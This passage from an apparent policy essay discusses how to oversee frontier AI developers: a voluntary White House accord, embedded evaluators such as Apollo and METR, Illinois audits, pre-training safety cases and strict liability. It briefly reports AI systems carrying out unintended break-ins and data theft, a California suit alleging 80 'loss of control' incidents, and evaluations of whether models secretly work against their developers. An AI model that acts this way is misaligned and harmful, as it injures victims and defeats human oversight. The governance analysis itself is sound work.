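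Self-interest makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If it doubled each group's chance of wrongly approving a step, from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of ten groups went ahead would rise from 65% to 89%. A vote among the groups would also help less, because they would all lean the same way.

METR (2026) found weak reasoning in Anthropic's judgement of its own risks. It reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey about model use whose sample, questions and framing were poor. Anthropic may still have been right about the risk.

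Companies can sometimes restrain themselves. Zico Kolter, who heads OpenAI's safety and security committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent, welcomed this but noted that the public knows little about when or why the committee asked for the delays.

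Competition can push companies further than is in their own interest. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms in a large enough market race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has negative expected value. So a company's willingness to race is poor evidence that it expects the result to be good. Some insiders say much the same about the real race. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calling the idea of racing at all costs "absurd" and describes AI leaders asking governments and other outsiders to impose restraint.

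Decision-makers outside the company also have interests that can bias them. Regulators are blamed for disasters they allowed, but seldom for cures they delayed. Evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access to a company's models. Moving the decision out of the company therefore replaces one bias with another, but the move is still useful if the new decision-maker has no stake in the model and has to publish its reasons.

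### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

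A shared promise could reduce the fear of falling behind, because each company knows that its American rivals have accepted the same duties. But the accord leaves the companies in charge of carrying out those duties. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

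A weak shared promise can also replace a stronger individual one. OpenAI said in November that its new outside assessments supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that they plausibly do, but notes that the assessments fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators employee-level access, which OpenAI did not mention.

### Embedded evaluators

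Evaluators working inside a company address the problem that only the company knows what it is doing. Anthropic, whose chief executive started the round of pledges in September, compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three levels of evaluator, and only METR has reached the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but, like METR, may publish without permission.

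These efforts are also small compared with bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds.

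OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, over four months | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff not on an approved list |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
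| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. She adds that talking with staff matters because "they tell you what you're missing". thezvi notes that none of the four assessors checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that this work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

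Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that gives Apollo some protection against OpenAI hiding bad news. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The paper calls this right to describe its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

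Employees may be reluctant to talk at all. In October, OpenAI fired three staff for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

Money can compromise evaluators as well. METR takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, though they provide access and computing credits. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture, with which it already had a joint business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter opposing such arrangements. Refusing all company money is safer for independence, but nobody has settled who else would pay for enough evaluators.

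### Audits required by law

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028. Companies covered by the law will not be able to cancel the audits when they become inconvenient, which they could do under a voluntary programme.

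AVERI, which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, supported the bill. It argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information companies do not publish. A pilot involving Google DeepMind tested a way to keep the evaluator's test questions hidden from Google, so that the company could not prepare its model for them.

The developer still chooses its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A compliance audit also checks whether a company has followed the rules, so a company can pass by following weak rules. Even a strict auditor would depend on tests that researchers consider unreliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the particular settings tested.

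### Safety cases before training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms need one. If a developer needed one before a large training run, it would have to show that its safeguards could handle the model it expected to produce, rather than wait for someone to prove the model dangerous.

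This requirement would also address the unilateralist's curse, provided that an outside body could refuse permission. An evaluator that can only publish a report does not stop the most optimistic developer from going ahead. A regulator with a veto could stop that developer, at least within its own country. It could also represent people whom no developer would think of asking.

By late 2026 OpenAI was writing safety cases and had agreed to show Transluce some of the documentation, but it still decided for itself whether its case was good enough. In November it proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before they reach each capability threshold. That would be a stronger check if an outsider judged the proof.

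Critics can reply that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a safety case written before training has to rely on forecasts. People may also write it to support a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. An AI developer with several uneventful training runs behind it could easily make the same assumption.

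### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, someone who causes harm usually pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes them pay however careful they were. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where some risk remains after every sensible precaution. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that testing and using advanced AI belong in this category. Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI makes a similar comparison with keeping wild animals, according to Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?*

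The rule suits careful actors who say their tests are worth the risk, because it lets them act on that judgment but makes them pay for any harm that results. This moves part of the risk back to the party that decides to run the tests and profits from them. Courts would not have to work out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. The rule could also help where criminal law does not, since American hacking law depends on intent and no human intended these break-ins.

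Porcaro admits that the case would not be easy to win. Courts have usually reserved strict liability for activities that threaten injury or property damage, while the AI break-ins mostly involved data theft. State legislatures could extend the rule, but in late 2026 that was still a proposal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

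Liability is least effective at preventing the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to take care to avoid such a disaster. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could cover.

A strict liability rule that covered testing but not releases could also lead developers to test less, since they could lower their bills by selling models without looking for their dangers. Victims can sue only if they know what happened, and some of the victims in 2026 did not, so strict liability would need to come with a duty to report such incidents.
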